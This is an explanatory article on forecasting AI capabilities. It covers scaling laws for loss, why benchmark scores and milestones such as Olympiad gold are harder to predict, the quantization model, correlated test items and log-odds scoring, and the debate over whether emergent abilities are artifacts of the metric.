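# Forecasting AI benchmark scores and capability milestones: between smooth trends and single events

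## What is being forecast: losses, test scores and milestones

Forecasting AI capabilities means estimating what future AI systems will be able to do. Most of the work concerns large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Companies then adapt these models to answer questions, write code or carry out tasks. Laboratories want forecasts before they commit hundreds of millions of dollars to training a single model. Governments want them because some abilities would be dangerous and rules take time to write.

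In early 2025, a forecaster could have tried to predict three things about a model that nobody had yet trained. The first was its loss, the average error it would make in predicting the next piece of text. The second was its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from law to chemistry. The third was whether it would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils, before the end of 2025. These forecasts draw on much the same evidence but differ greatly in difficulty. Loss is the easiest to predict because it tends to follow a simple curve. An Olympiad result is the hardest because it can depend on one problem, or on whether the laboratory attempts the contest at all. Test scores fall somewhere between, and there is real disagreement about where.

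### Loss and the scaling laws

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that followed. The model's loss is the average of these values over a large body of text, measured in nats. A model that always assigned a probability of 1 to the correct token would have a loss of zero. A loss of 2 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens is e^(-2), or about 13.5%.

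Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. For most language models it is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. DeepMind trained Chinchilla in 2022 with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or sometimes a test score, to model size, data or compute. The basic form is

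$$L(C) = E + aC^{-b}$$

where C is compute and E, a and b are constants that researchers estimate from finished training runs. E is the floor. Text is not fully predictable, so some error remains however large the model. Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log a − b log C, a straight line, and the forecasting method follows directly: train several cheap models, draw the line through them and extend it to the expensive one.

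Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues made this method famous in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found trends that held over as many as seven orders of magnitude. Their formula for compute had no floor and an exponent of about 0.050, so ten times more compute lowered the loss by about 11%. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out that, at that rate, halving the loss takes about a million times more compute, so the returns, though predictable, are poor.

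Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted more than 400 models with a formula that has a floor and treats size and data separately:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

If a laboratory splits its compute between N and D in the best proportion, this reduces to the basic form with b = αβ/(α + β). In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found an error in the published constants by reading 240 data points off one of the original charts and fitting them again. Their corrected floor is 1.82 nats, and their exponents give b ≈ 0.18, so multiplying compute by ten removes about a third of the loss above the floor. Going from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP lowers the loss from about 1.96 to 1.91 and raises the probability that the model typically assigns to the correct token from about 14.1%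 to 14.8%. A forecaster can be confident about the loss without knowing what the new model can do that the old one could not.

Marin's *About Delphi*, which describes a family of openly released models from 2026, reports that a forecast registered in advance came within 0.2% of the final loss of a 10^23 FLOP run, using 300 times less compute than the run itself. This is very accurate, though the percentage slightly overstates how well the method works. On the corrected Chinchilla fit, the floor that training cannot reduce makes up nearly nine tenths of the loss at that scale, so a 0.2% error in the total would be an error of about 2% in the part that training can change.

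Even so, a scaling law holds only for the way of training it describes. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that with ten times more compute, a model should be 5.5 times larger and its dataset only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. They traced much of the difference to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how training steps shrink over a run. The earlier team had used the same schedule length for every run, which made training on less data look worse than it was. To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data, and Chinchilla performed clearly better. Besiroglu and colleagues found the published confidence intervals too narrow, calculating that such precision would have required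 about 600,000 training runs.

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that an error in the exponent makes a forecast less accurate the further the line extends beyond the pilot models, and that an uncertain floor adds to the forecast error. The word "scaling" also does not always refer to the relationship that Kaplan and Hoffmann measured. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) notes that the industry has applied the word in turn to parameters, data, reinforcement learning and the time a model spends on an answer, whereas the clear relationship is between parameters, the amount of text from one fixed source, and loss on that same kind of text.

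### From answers to a score, and from a score to a milestone

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The evaluator gives the model each question in a set format, extracts the answer from its output, scores it and averages the scores. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, where guessing would score about 25% because each question has four options.

The subject scores behind that average vary widely, with 92% on US foreign policy and 31% on abstract algebra. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects, equally well in two and worse in four. In college mathematics it scored 32% to Gopher's 37%. That subject has only about a hundred questions, so the five-point gap could easily be luck. The standard error of a score p on n independent questions is √(p(1−p)/n), which is almost five points here and well under one point over the thousands of questions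 in the whole examination. A forecast that the better-trained model would score higher would have been right for MMLU as a whole but wrong for college mathematics.

The scoring rule also discards information. A model that gives the right option a probability of 30% gets the same mark as one that gives it 99%, if both rank it first. A hard metric, such as exact match, gives no partial credit, so a nine-digit sum with one wrong digit counts as a failure. A smooth metric, such as the probability given to the right answer, shows small improvements.

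A capability milestone is a threshold, such as a gold medal or 90% on an examination, and the forecaster predicts whether a model will reach it by a deadline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025 by solving five of the six problems. Each problem is worth a sixth of the marks, so an unexpected result on one of them can throw off a forecast far more than it would on a test with thousands of questions.

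If a milestone depends on a score that rises steadily by r points a year, an error of e points in the forecast score will put the forecast date off by about e/r years. A five-point error shifts the date by three months on a benchmark that gains twenty points a year, but by two and a half years on one that gains two points a year. Some milestones have no underlying score. A mathematician or a machine either proves a given conjecture or does not, and there may be no earlier series of partial results to extrapolate from.

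### Averages and single events

Loss can be forecast largely because it is an average over so many tokens. Kaplan and colleagues, for example, set aside about 660 million for testing. If a model suddenly learns to close brackets or to name the capital of Mongolia, the average will not visibly change. Many such small improvements, arriving at different times and for unrelated reasons, add up to a steady decline in loss.

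A single cause or decision can settle events at the other extreme. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that GPT-4.5's technical gains were in line with the scaling laws, but OpenAI still withdrew the model, which no one could have forecast from a loss curve alone. Averaging also has limits, because it removes only the effects of independent causes. If test questions have leaked into the training text, or a laboratory has chosen a bad learning-rate schedule, the whole average shifts, and a larger test does not help.

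*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, was an early and influential statement of this contrast. They argued that large models have a predictable loss on a broad range of text but also specific abilities that nobody can predict. They reasoned that performance on any one task can change quickly while overall performance changes slowly, because each task is a tiny part of everything a model might produce. The paper compares this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a day than for a season.

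In some published results, test scores rose sharply as models grew. OpenAI's GPT-3 added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time in all versions below 6 billion parameters, 8% of the time at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Gopher scored under 30% on MMLU in its versions below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. A group of Google models that write short programs solved 6% of problems at 68 billion parameters and 13% at 138 billion, after hardly improving over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

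The addition case is the most striking, but GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the results cannot show whether performance jumped suddenly or rose steeply but gradually between those sizes. The programming case is weaker because a seven-point rise is modest and looks dramatic mainly because so little progress came before it. The three examples were picked because they jump, so they cannot show how common jumps are. They do show that loss can fall smoothly while performance on a particular task improves very unevenly.

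Ganguli and colleagues also pointed out that a model may have abilities nobody has thought to test, which extrapolation cannot address. To illustrate this, they gave language models short descriptions of criminal defendants and asked whether each would reoffend, a use they explicitly opposed. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool, and it showed similar racial bias. Accuracy rose with model size, so a trend line might have predicted it fairly well if anyone had thought to test for this ability.

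### Why benchmark scores lie between the two

A benchmark score is somewhat like an average because it pools many questions, and it usually improves with lower loss. But *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes individual tasks that improve steadily with scale, others that level off and some that get worse. Abilities that appear abruptly, score ceilings, and choices made in training and testing the model all make scores deviate from the smooth curve.

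*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard term for an abrupt ability. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a chart, the score stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that this is the most widely used definition. Some researchers also want evidence of a reorganisation inside the model, and researchers disagree about whether the jumps come from the scoring rule.

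When scores stay flat as models grow, experts can misjudge what would raise them, as a case collected by Wei and colleagues shows. The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model, given one worked example, did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with about eight times more compute, and it scored above chance, an improvement that the earlier flat scores had given no sign of.

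Test scores also have a ceiling. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU in 2022, about 42 points above guessing, and a second gain of that size would have exceeded 100%. By the time of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading models scored over 90%. A straight-line trend in scores must eventually flatten. Once the best models all score near the top, which is called saturation, the benchmark no longer distinguishes them, even if they are still improving. The formula for loss includes its floor as a constant to estimate, but a line fitted to test scores often has no term for the ceiling.

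Results also depend on who trains and tests the model. In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, GPT-3 began to do simple arithmetic at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, while Google's LaMDA needed about 10^23, five times as much, so the threshold evidently depended on the model family as well as the task. Evaluators also differ in elicitation, which is everything they do to get a model's best performance, including the prompts, tools, number of attempts and thinking time they give it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of models that became sharply better at adding large numbers when prompted to work step by step. The same report attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training (the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the first large run on text) and to extra computation at the time of use. A scaling law fitted to that first run does not account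 for either.

Such differences can change even the shape of a trend. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared two studies that trained models on some of the same text and tested them on some of the same benchmarks. On a set of common-sense questions, scores in one study rose and fell as the loss improved, while in the other they followed a clean curve. The studies differed in details such as model architecture and the number of answer options. Lourie, Hu and Cho also re-examined 46 tasks from the first study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18.

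Eighteen out of 46 were predictable, so benchmark scores can sometimes be forecast, but not reliably enough to trust a trend line without checking it. It is therefore more useful to ask which features of a score make it forecastable than to ask whether AI progress can be forecast.

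## Theory: how a smooth average can hide abrupt changes

Simple mathematics can explain why a model's score on a particular test jumps while its loss falls smoothly. The test may require many things to go right at once, so a small improvement in each makes a large difference to the score. Or the model may learn individual skills abruptly but at different times, so the loss, which averages over them, falls smoothly.

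### Tasks with many steps

Suppose a task takes k steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the answer. If mistakes are independent, the probability of success is p^k. With 20 steps, raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 raises success from about 12% to 82%. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.60 has no noticeable effect, because success only rises from about one in a million to one in 27,000. Long sums, proofs and computer programs all have this structure.

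Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, based their case against emergence on this formula, while admitting that mistakes are not really independent. If a model either follows the whole procedure correctly or gets every step wrong, a per-step accuracy of 90% gives a success rate of 90%, not 12%. A model that notices and corrects its own errors will also succeed more often than the formula predicts.

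How abrupt the rise looks depends on the chart's horizontal axis. If ℓ = −ln p is the loss on a single step, the probability of success on all k steps is e^(−kℓ). Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 requires cutting ℓ by a factor of about ten. In the corrected Chinchilla fit, ten times more compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor. If the loss on these steps fell at that rate, a tenfold cut would take hundreds of thousands of times more compute, and the score would rise gradually over several generations of models.

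*Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) extends the argument to models that always output their top-ranked token, and describes answer length as an amplifier that sharpens the transition. Longer answers do sharpen it on a chart of success against p. But if ℓ falls as a power of compute, then on the usual logarithmic compute axis, a longer answer moves the curve to the right without changing its shape.

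GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit sums rose from 8% to 80% between its two largest versions. Under the p^k formula, the loss per step must have fallen by a factor of about 11, whatever the number of steps. Over the same range of sizes, the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured for model size implies that the average loss fell by less than a fifth. So the formula can explain how a rapid improvement in single steps becomes a dramatic one in whole sums, but not why the steps improved so much faster than the model's predictions in general.

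A gradual measure that predicts an abrupt change can also be hard to find in advance. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump grows steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises abruptly. A coach can anticipate success by measuring height, and an evaluator can do the same for addition by checking each digit. But Barak notes that people often cannot break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts before somebody has solved it. He concludes that even a precise forecast of a model's loss may not reveal which tasks it will solve that a model trained with a tenth of the compute cannot.

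### Many small thresholds

A second model does allow one skill to improve much faster than the average. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that what a network learns comes in indivisible pieces, which they called quanta. A quantum might be a fact, a rule of grammar or a procedure for adding numbers, and the network either has it or lacks it. They made two further assumptions: the network learns the most frequently used quanta first, and the frequencies follow a power law. If i is a quantum's place in the order, the share of tokens that need it is

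$$p_i \propto i^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

for some positive constant α. The derivation is short. Assume that each token depends on one quantum, and that its loss drops from a high value to a low one when the network learns that quantum. After n quanta, the average loss is

$$L_n = L_{\text{low}} + (L_{\text{high}} - L_{\text{low}}) \sum_{i>n} p_i$$

The sum is the share of tokens whose quantum the network has not yet learned. For a power law, that share shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−α), so the loss above its floor also follows a power law.

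With α = 1, which makes the arithmetic easy, the network still lacks the right skill for about 6% of tokens after learning 10 quanta, 0.6% after 100 and 0.06% after 1,000, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. When the network learns the fiftieth quantum, the loss on that quantum's tokens drops from high to low, but they make up only about one in 4,000 tokens, so the average loss barely moves.

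Michaud and colleagues derived a scaling law from quanta by assuming that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. A network ten times larger then holds ten times as many quanta, and the loss above the floor falls as N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters. For data, they assumed that the network needs a fixed number of examples of each quantum. With α = 1, a quantum ten times further down the list is a hundred times rarer, so learning it takes a hundred times more text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines the two limits in one formula. Repeated passes over the same text add no new rare skills, so a larger model gains less when fresh text is scarce.

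Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on data built to fit it. The task in a parity problem is to determine whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. They made 500 versions, each using a different set of three bits out of 100, and added extra bits to identify the version. The most common version came up about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. They trained small networks with 10 to 500 neurons in a single hidden layer, and varied the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples. The overall loss fell as a power law with scale. But on each version, the networks failed below some rough scale and succeeded above it, and they generally learned the common versions first.

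The experiment shows that a smooth scaling law can consist of sudden gains, but not that ordinary text has the same structure. Even in parity problems, the gains are not entirely sudden. Barak's Windows on Theory post describes an experiment in which loss and error dropped abruptly although the network's weights on the relevant bits had been growing gradually, so someone looking at the weights would have had some warning.

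The evidence from language is much less clear. Michaud and colleagues examined Pythia, a family of openly released language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. Across the six smallest models, average loss fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.083. The largest model did not fit this trend well, and they left it out of the estimate. On some individual tokens, the loss dropped at one particular size, as the theory predicts for a token that depends on a single quantum. On most tokens, it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues call these tokens polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on many genes. But we would expect gradual improvement even if quanta did not exist, and they concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They also had only one training run at each size, so some of the sharp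 drops could be noise.

Michaud and colleagues next looked for the quanta themselves. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those that would push the model's parameters in similar directions during training. Many groups made sense, such as one made up of tokens that continue a numerical sequence. If group sizes reflect how often the model uses each quantum, they should fall with rank as a power law with a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more.

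That agreement is weaker than it looks, because the forecast depends on how far the slope is from −1. With a slope of −1.08, ten times more parameters remove about 17% of the loss above the floor, whereas with −1.24 they would remove about 42%. The measurement is compatible with the theory, but also with a wide range of other scaling laws.

Later work has questioned the quantization model's assumptions. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model gives good exponents for model size but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. It proposes a "Domino" model, in which the network learns skills one after another at a steady pace, which seems closer to published scaling laws. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives a power law for the waiting times between discoveries from the distribution of barriers a network must cross, instead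 of assuming one.

Frequency alone may not determine the order in which models learn skills, since some skills depend on others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence from checkpoints saved during training that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) finds that the order of learning is similar across model families and can be predicted from the models' internal representations. This apparent stability is encouraging for forecasters, because a theory of thresholds would be of little use if every new model crossed them in a different order.

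The most direct search for hidden jumps is *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025). The researchers trained a 9-million-parameter transformer to add three-digit numbers and tracked its loss on every digit of the answers. Grouping digits by the shape of their loss curves separated hundreds from tens but did not isolate the skill of carrying a one. In the best group, only 51% of the digits involved a carry. The researchers then split each change in loss into parts, one for each of a set of directions in which the model's parameters were moving. Grouping by those parts produced a cluster in which 97% of the digits involved a carry, so the model had learned something specific about carrying that was not visible in its ordinary loss curves.

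With the same method, they found that about 36% of the clusters had a breakthrough after the average loss had levelled off, compared with none when they used the ordinary curves. However, they define a breakthrough broadly, as the moment when a curve accelerates most. Every curve has such a moment, so the figure shows when learning speeds up but gives little information about how sharply. A 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia gave similar results, with clusters for particular grammatical constructions. Both models are very small by current standards. The jumps also occur during a single training run, whereas a forecaster usually wants to compare finished models of different sizes.

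If the quantization model is roughly right, a test score will rise gradually when the test draws on quanta scattered throughout the order, and abruptly when it depends on one quantum or on several close together. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. With Pythia's exponent, a skill ten times rarer than another should appear in a model about eight times larger. To use this, though, a forecaster has to recognise the skill in ordinary text before any model has it, which is Barak's difficulty again.

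### When test items succeed or fail together

In the quantization model, loss stays smooth because the network learns many quanta at different times. A benchmark tests far fewer skills, and its items may all depend on the same one.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that the next model has an even chance of getting each of n test items right. The standard deviation s for a single item, scored 0 or 1, is then 0.5. Let r be the correlation between any two items: it is zero if success on one would tell the forecaster nothing about the other, and one if the model will get either both right or both wrong. The variance of the average score is

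$$\text{Var} = \frac{s^2\,(1 + (n-1)\,r)}{n}$$

With 100 items and r = 0, the standard deviation of the score is five percentage points. With r = 0.3, it is about 28 points, and adding items hardly reduces it: with 10,000 items it would still be above 27. These figures illustrate the formula and do not describe any actual benchmark.

Items can be correlated in this way because they depend on a shared skill. If the next model has a 50% chance of having the skill, and would answer each item correctly 77% of the time with it and 23% of the time without it, the correlation between items, r, is about 0.3. The forecaster's average prediction is 50%, but the score will almost certainly be close to either 77% or 23%, so the whole benchmark behaves like a single event.

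Survey statisticians call the factor 1 + (n − 1)r the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies it to repeated or related questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to miss several questions at once. Accounting for this raised the standard error from 0.44 points, as given by the usual formula, to 1.34. For MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. By the design-effect formula, that increase corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between versions of the same problem.

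So a correlation of 0.3 is realistic for closely related questions. But the correlation holds within each group of ten, and the 250 groups are largely independent, which is why MGSM scores do not swing by 28 points. A swing that large would require a correlation across the entire benchmark.

Some correlation of that kind almost certainly exists. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows that if a single underlying ability accounts for the answers, every pair of items is positively correlated across models, since stronger models do better on all of them. But a forecaster who can predict that ability from the loss has removed most of the shared uncertainty, so the r in the formula depends on the forecaster's knowledge as well as on the benchmark. It should be small for a test on which each new model has gained a few points, and could be very large for a test that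 no model has begun to solve.

### Scores near zero and near 100%

Progress is hard to see on a benchmark that no model has begun to solve. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 attempts. On a test of 300 such problems, the expected number of correct answers is 0.03, and the probability of scoring zero is 0.9999^300, or 97%, so the model will usually get the same score as one that never succeeds. Even a model with a true success rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting nothing right. The success rate could therefore rise a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%, while the published score stays at 0% or rises only to 1%.

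A test can't register a change smaller than one item, which is a third of a percentage point on a 300-item test. Schaeffer and colleagues count this coarse resolution among the causes of apparent emergence. If a model's success rate is 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Researchers can get that many by running the model many times on each problem, and some use this technique to make predictions.

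When a model scores zero, the usual standard error is also zero, as if it were certain that the model cannot do the task. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Multiple-choice tests can also hide slight ability. With four options and 300 questions, guessing gives an expected score of 25% with a standard error of 2.5 points, so a model that knows a little and has an expected score of 27% is hard to distinguish from one that knows nothing.

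Percentages also distort the size of a change near either end of the scale. Going from 0.01% to 0.1% is a tenfold improvement but adds less than a tenth of a point. Going from 99% to 99.9% removes nine errors in ten and adds less than one point. The log-odds of a success rate p, ln(p/(1−p)), treat these changes more sensibly. Each of them adds about 2.3, as much as a rise from 50% to 91%. The 20-step task from the start of the section looks like this on both scales:

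| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task | Expected correct answers out of 300 | Log-odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.01% | 0.03 | −9.2 |
| 71% | 0.1% | 0.3 | −6.8 |
| 79% | 0.9% | 3 | −4.7 |
| 90% | 12% | 36 | −2.0 |
| 99% | 82% | 245 | +1.5 |

In percentages, the score barely changes over the first three rows and then rises sharply. In log-odds, the model improves by two to four units at every step, and more than half of the total improvement comes before the score reaches 12%.

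Item response theory, which comes from the statistics of school examinations, gives a deeper reason to prefer log-odds. In its simplest version, the log-odds that a test taker answers an item correctly equal the test taker's ability plus the item's easiness, so a given gain in ability adds the same amount to the log-odds on every item, hard or easy. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) treats language models as the test takers and adds a term for models that do unexpectedly well on certain groups of items, since two models with the same overall ability can have different strengths. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) reports each model's estimated ability instead of its percentage score and picks items to suit the model under test.

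Log-odds cannot recover information missing from the test results. A score of 0 out of 300, for example, has log-odds of minus infinity, and the only remedy is to use more attempts or easier items. Some curves also remain uneven after the change of scale. If a whole benchmark depends on one skill, a model's log-odds will jump along with its score when it acquires that skill.

A total can improve smoothly while some of its parts change abruptly, so a smooth loss curve is no evidence against an abrupt change in a particular ability. We can't tell from the mathematics whether a gradual or an abrupt change lies behind a given score. GPT-3's jump in addition could have come from rapid but steady improvement on each digit, or from the model learning to carry. One way to tell these apart is to check how much probability the smaller versions already gave to the right digits.

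## Is sudden emergence an artifact of the metric?

OpenAI's addition test counted a sum as correct only if GPT-3 got every digit right. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that most reported jumps come from scoring rules like this one, and that the models themselves improve steadily. Defenders of emergence have replied that some jumps remain under more forgiving scoring.

Both sides use the word "smooth" for three different claims about progress. The first is that a model's behavior, meaning the probabilities it gives to possible answers, changes gradually with scale. The second is that its score rises gradually. The third is that someone who had tested only the smaller models could have predicted the larger model's score. A gradual change in behavior can produce an abrupt jump in score, as in the 20-step task. A gradually rising score can still turn upward at a point nobody expected.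 An abrupt change can be easy to forecast, as with water that boils at 100°C.

### The jumps in BIG-bench

Wei and colleagues collected test scores from several families of language models and plotted them against training compute on a logarithmic scale, with one point per model. Many of the scores came from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks, ranging from finding checkmate in one move to matching Swahili proverbs with English ones. The models typically saw a few worked examples in the prompt but had no training on the task.

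Two members of Wei's team sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by how scores changed as models grew. On 67 tasks, scores stayed near chance and then rose well above it. The rise came with GPT-3 or LaMDA on 25 of these and only with PaLM on the other 42. Scores improved steadily on 58 tasks, and no model beat chance on another 45. The remaining 40 fitted none of these groups, for example because they had too few questions or because larger models did worse. Wei and colleagues accept that "near chance" is a matter of judgment, so the count is rough, but jumps were about as common as steady improvement. Wei later published a longer list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, and invited readers to send in any he had missed.

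TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, is a typical case. DeepMind's Gopher did no better than chance with 7.1 billion parameters, but scored more than 20 points above chance with 280 billion. The larger version took about 43 times as much training compute, and the comparison includes no Gopher model between the two, so only one data point shows the jump. Wei and colleagues listed BIG-bench's version of TruthfulQA among the tasks on which models beat chance but scores did not depend on scale.

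Wei and colleagues were surprised to find jumps on relatively few arithmetic tasks, which should jump most often if errors compounding over many steps were the main cause. Jumps were most common on tasks involving analogies, word meanings, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotions. Thresholds varied between model families, as they did for arithmetic. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA scored near chance, despite using less training compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data or a different way of splitting numbers into digits might explain this.

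### Arithmetic scored in two ways

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation with token edit distance, a metric that gives partial credit by counting the tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the model's answer. Suppose an answer has five tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability p. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the expected number of wrong tokens falls in equal steps, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, while the chance of a perfect answer rises from 3% to 17% to 59%.

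They then tested the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered publicly in March 2023, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. For longer answers, exact-match scores showed the familiar jump, but edit distance improved steadily on the same outputs. When the researchers generated more test questions, they found that even the small models were right more often than chance. Accuracy also fell as answers got longer, roughly as the p^k formula predicts.

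Because the outputs were identical, the difference in shape must come from the scoring. The smoothness of the underlying improvement is less certain. There were only four models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next, so an abrupt change between those two could have gone unnoticed. Schaeffer and colleagues list a shortage of large models among the causes of apparent jumps, and the same shortage weakens their evidence that improvement is smooth.

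Edit distance is also an odd measure of skill at addition. If the right answer is 5,000, then 4,999 has four wrong digits and 9,000 has only one. A model could improve its edit distance by learning how long the answer should be, or by estimating the leading digit, without learning to carry. We therefore can't tell from the steady curve whether the model learned to carry gradually or all at once.

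Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact match is often what we care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and any rule for giving partial credit to 37 would be arbitrary. This is a good reason to keep reporting exact match, and the point matters for milestones, which rarely give partial credit. But Wei's reply does not address the argument about the model's behavior, because a model that improved gradually can still seem suddenly useful to a user.

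His second reply is that some jumps do not disappear. In the 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues measured LaMDA's loss on the correct answers to six BIG-bench tasks that jumped. On all six, the loss improved while the score was still at chance, as would be expected if the jumps were artifacts of the metric. But on one task, converting words into or out of the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss curve also bent sharply where the score jumped. They also rescored three tasks with metrics that give credit for partly correct text, and the jumps still appeared at the same model scale.

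The rescoring is weaker evidence than it seems, because a metric that gives partial credit can still change sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues simulated ROUGE-L-Sum, one of BIG-bench's text-overlap metrics, and found that the score fell steeply when errors per token rose slightly, for example from 5% to 10%. The bend in the loss is stronger evidence, because loss is the smooth metric that scaling laws are based on.

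Wei's most important point for a forecaster is that a smooth substitute would matter a great deal if it could predict the hard score, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that any could. He and his co-authors could not use the loss curves for their six tasks to predict where the scores would rise.

### Small tests, gaps between models and logarithmic axes

Schaeffer and colleagues offer chance as another possible explanation for sudden jumps, besides the choice of metric. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of combinations at about a million, though these figures multiply to 88,000 and few tasks use every metric. Either way, some curves will jump by chance. One of the tasks that Wei and colleagues examined closely has only 32 questions, so its scores have a standard error of up to nine percentage points.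 Chance is a much less plausible explanation for jumps on MMLU, which has far more questions.

Other critics attribute some sudden jumps to the logarithmic axis, which squeezes the large models together and can make a steady rise look sudden. Wei redrew one of his charts with a linear axis, and a jump between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still visible. The choice of axis does change where GPT-3's scores on three-digit sums rise most steeply, which is between the two largest versions on a logarithmic axis but between the 6-billion and 13-billion versions on a linear one. Scores rose by about one point per billion parameters between those two versions and by less than half a point per billion after that. But laboratories increase the size of their models by multiples (each version of PaLM was roughly eight times larger than the last), so a forecaster who wants to predict the effect of the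 next multiple needs the logarithmic axis.

A related objection is that any jump would become a continuous curve if someone trained enough models of intermediate size. Wei largely agrees, since nobody expects one extra parameter to raise accuracy from 50% to 90%. But he argues that nobody could predict the rise from the flat part of the curve. He contrasts GPT-4's loss, which could be predicted from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, with abilities that nobody could predict even from models trained with half the compute.

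### Multiple-choice questions and the Brier score

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined which metrics produce jumps across all of BIG-bench. They used a formula that divides the total change in score by the typical change from one model to the next. If five models score 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, the result is 4, but if they score 2, 3, 2, 3 and 40, it is 38. High values appeared under at most five of the 39 metrics that BIG-bench tasks use as their main score. In Wei's hand-labeled list of emergent abilities, jumps appeared under four metrics, and two of these, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the abilities.

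This figure is the best-known evidence for the artifact argument, but it needs a baseline. If exact match and multiple choice were the main metrics for nearly all the tasks, they would also be the metrics for nearly all the jumps, whatever the cause. The 92% supports the argument only if these metrics are used for a much smaller share of the tasks that did not jump.

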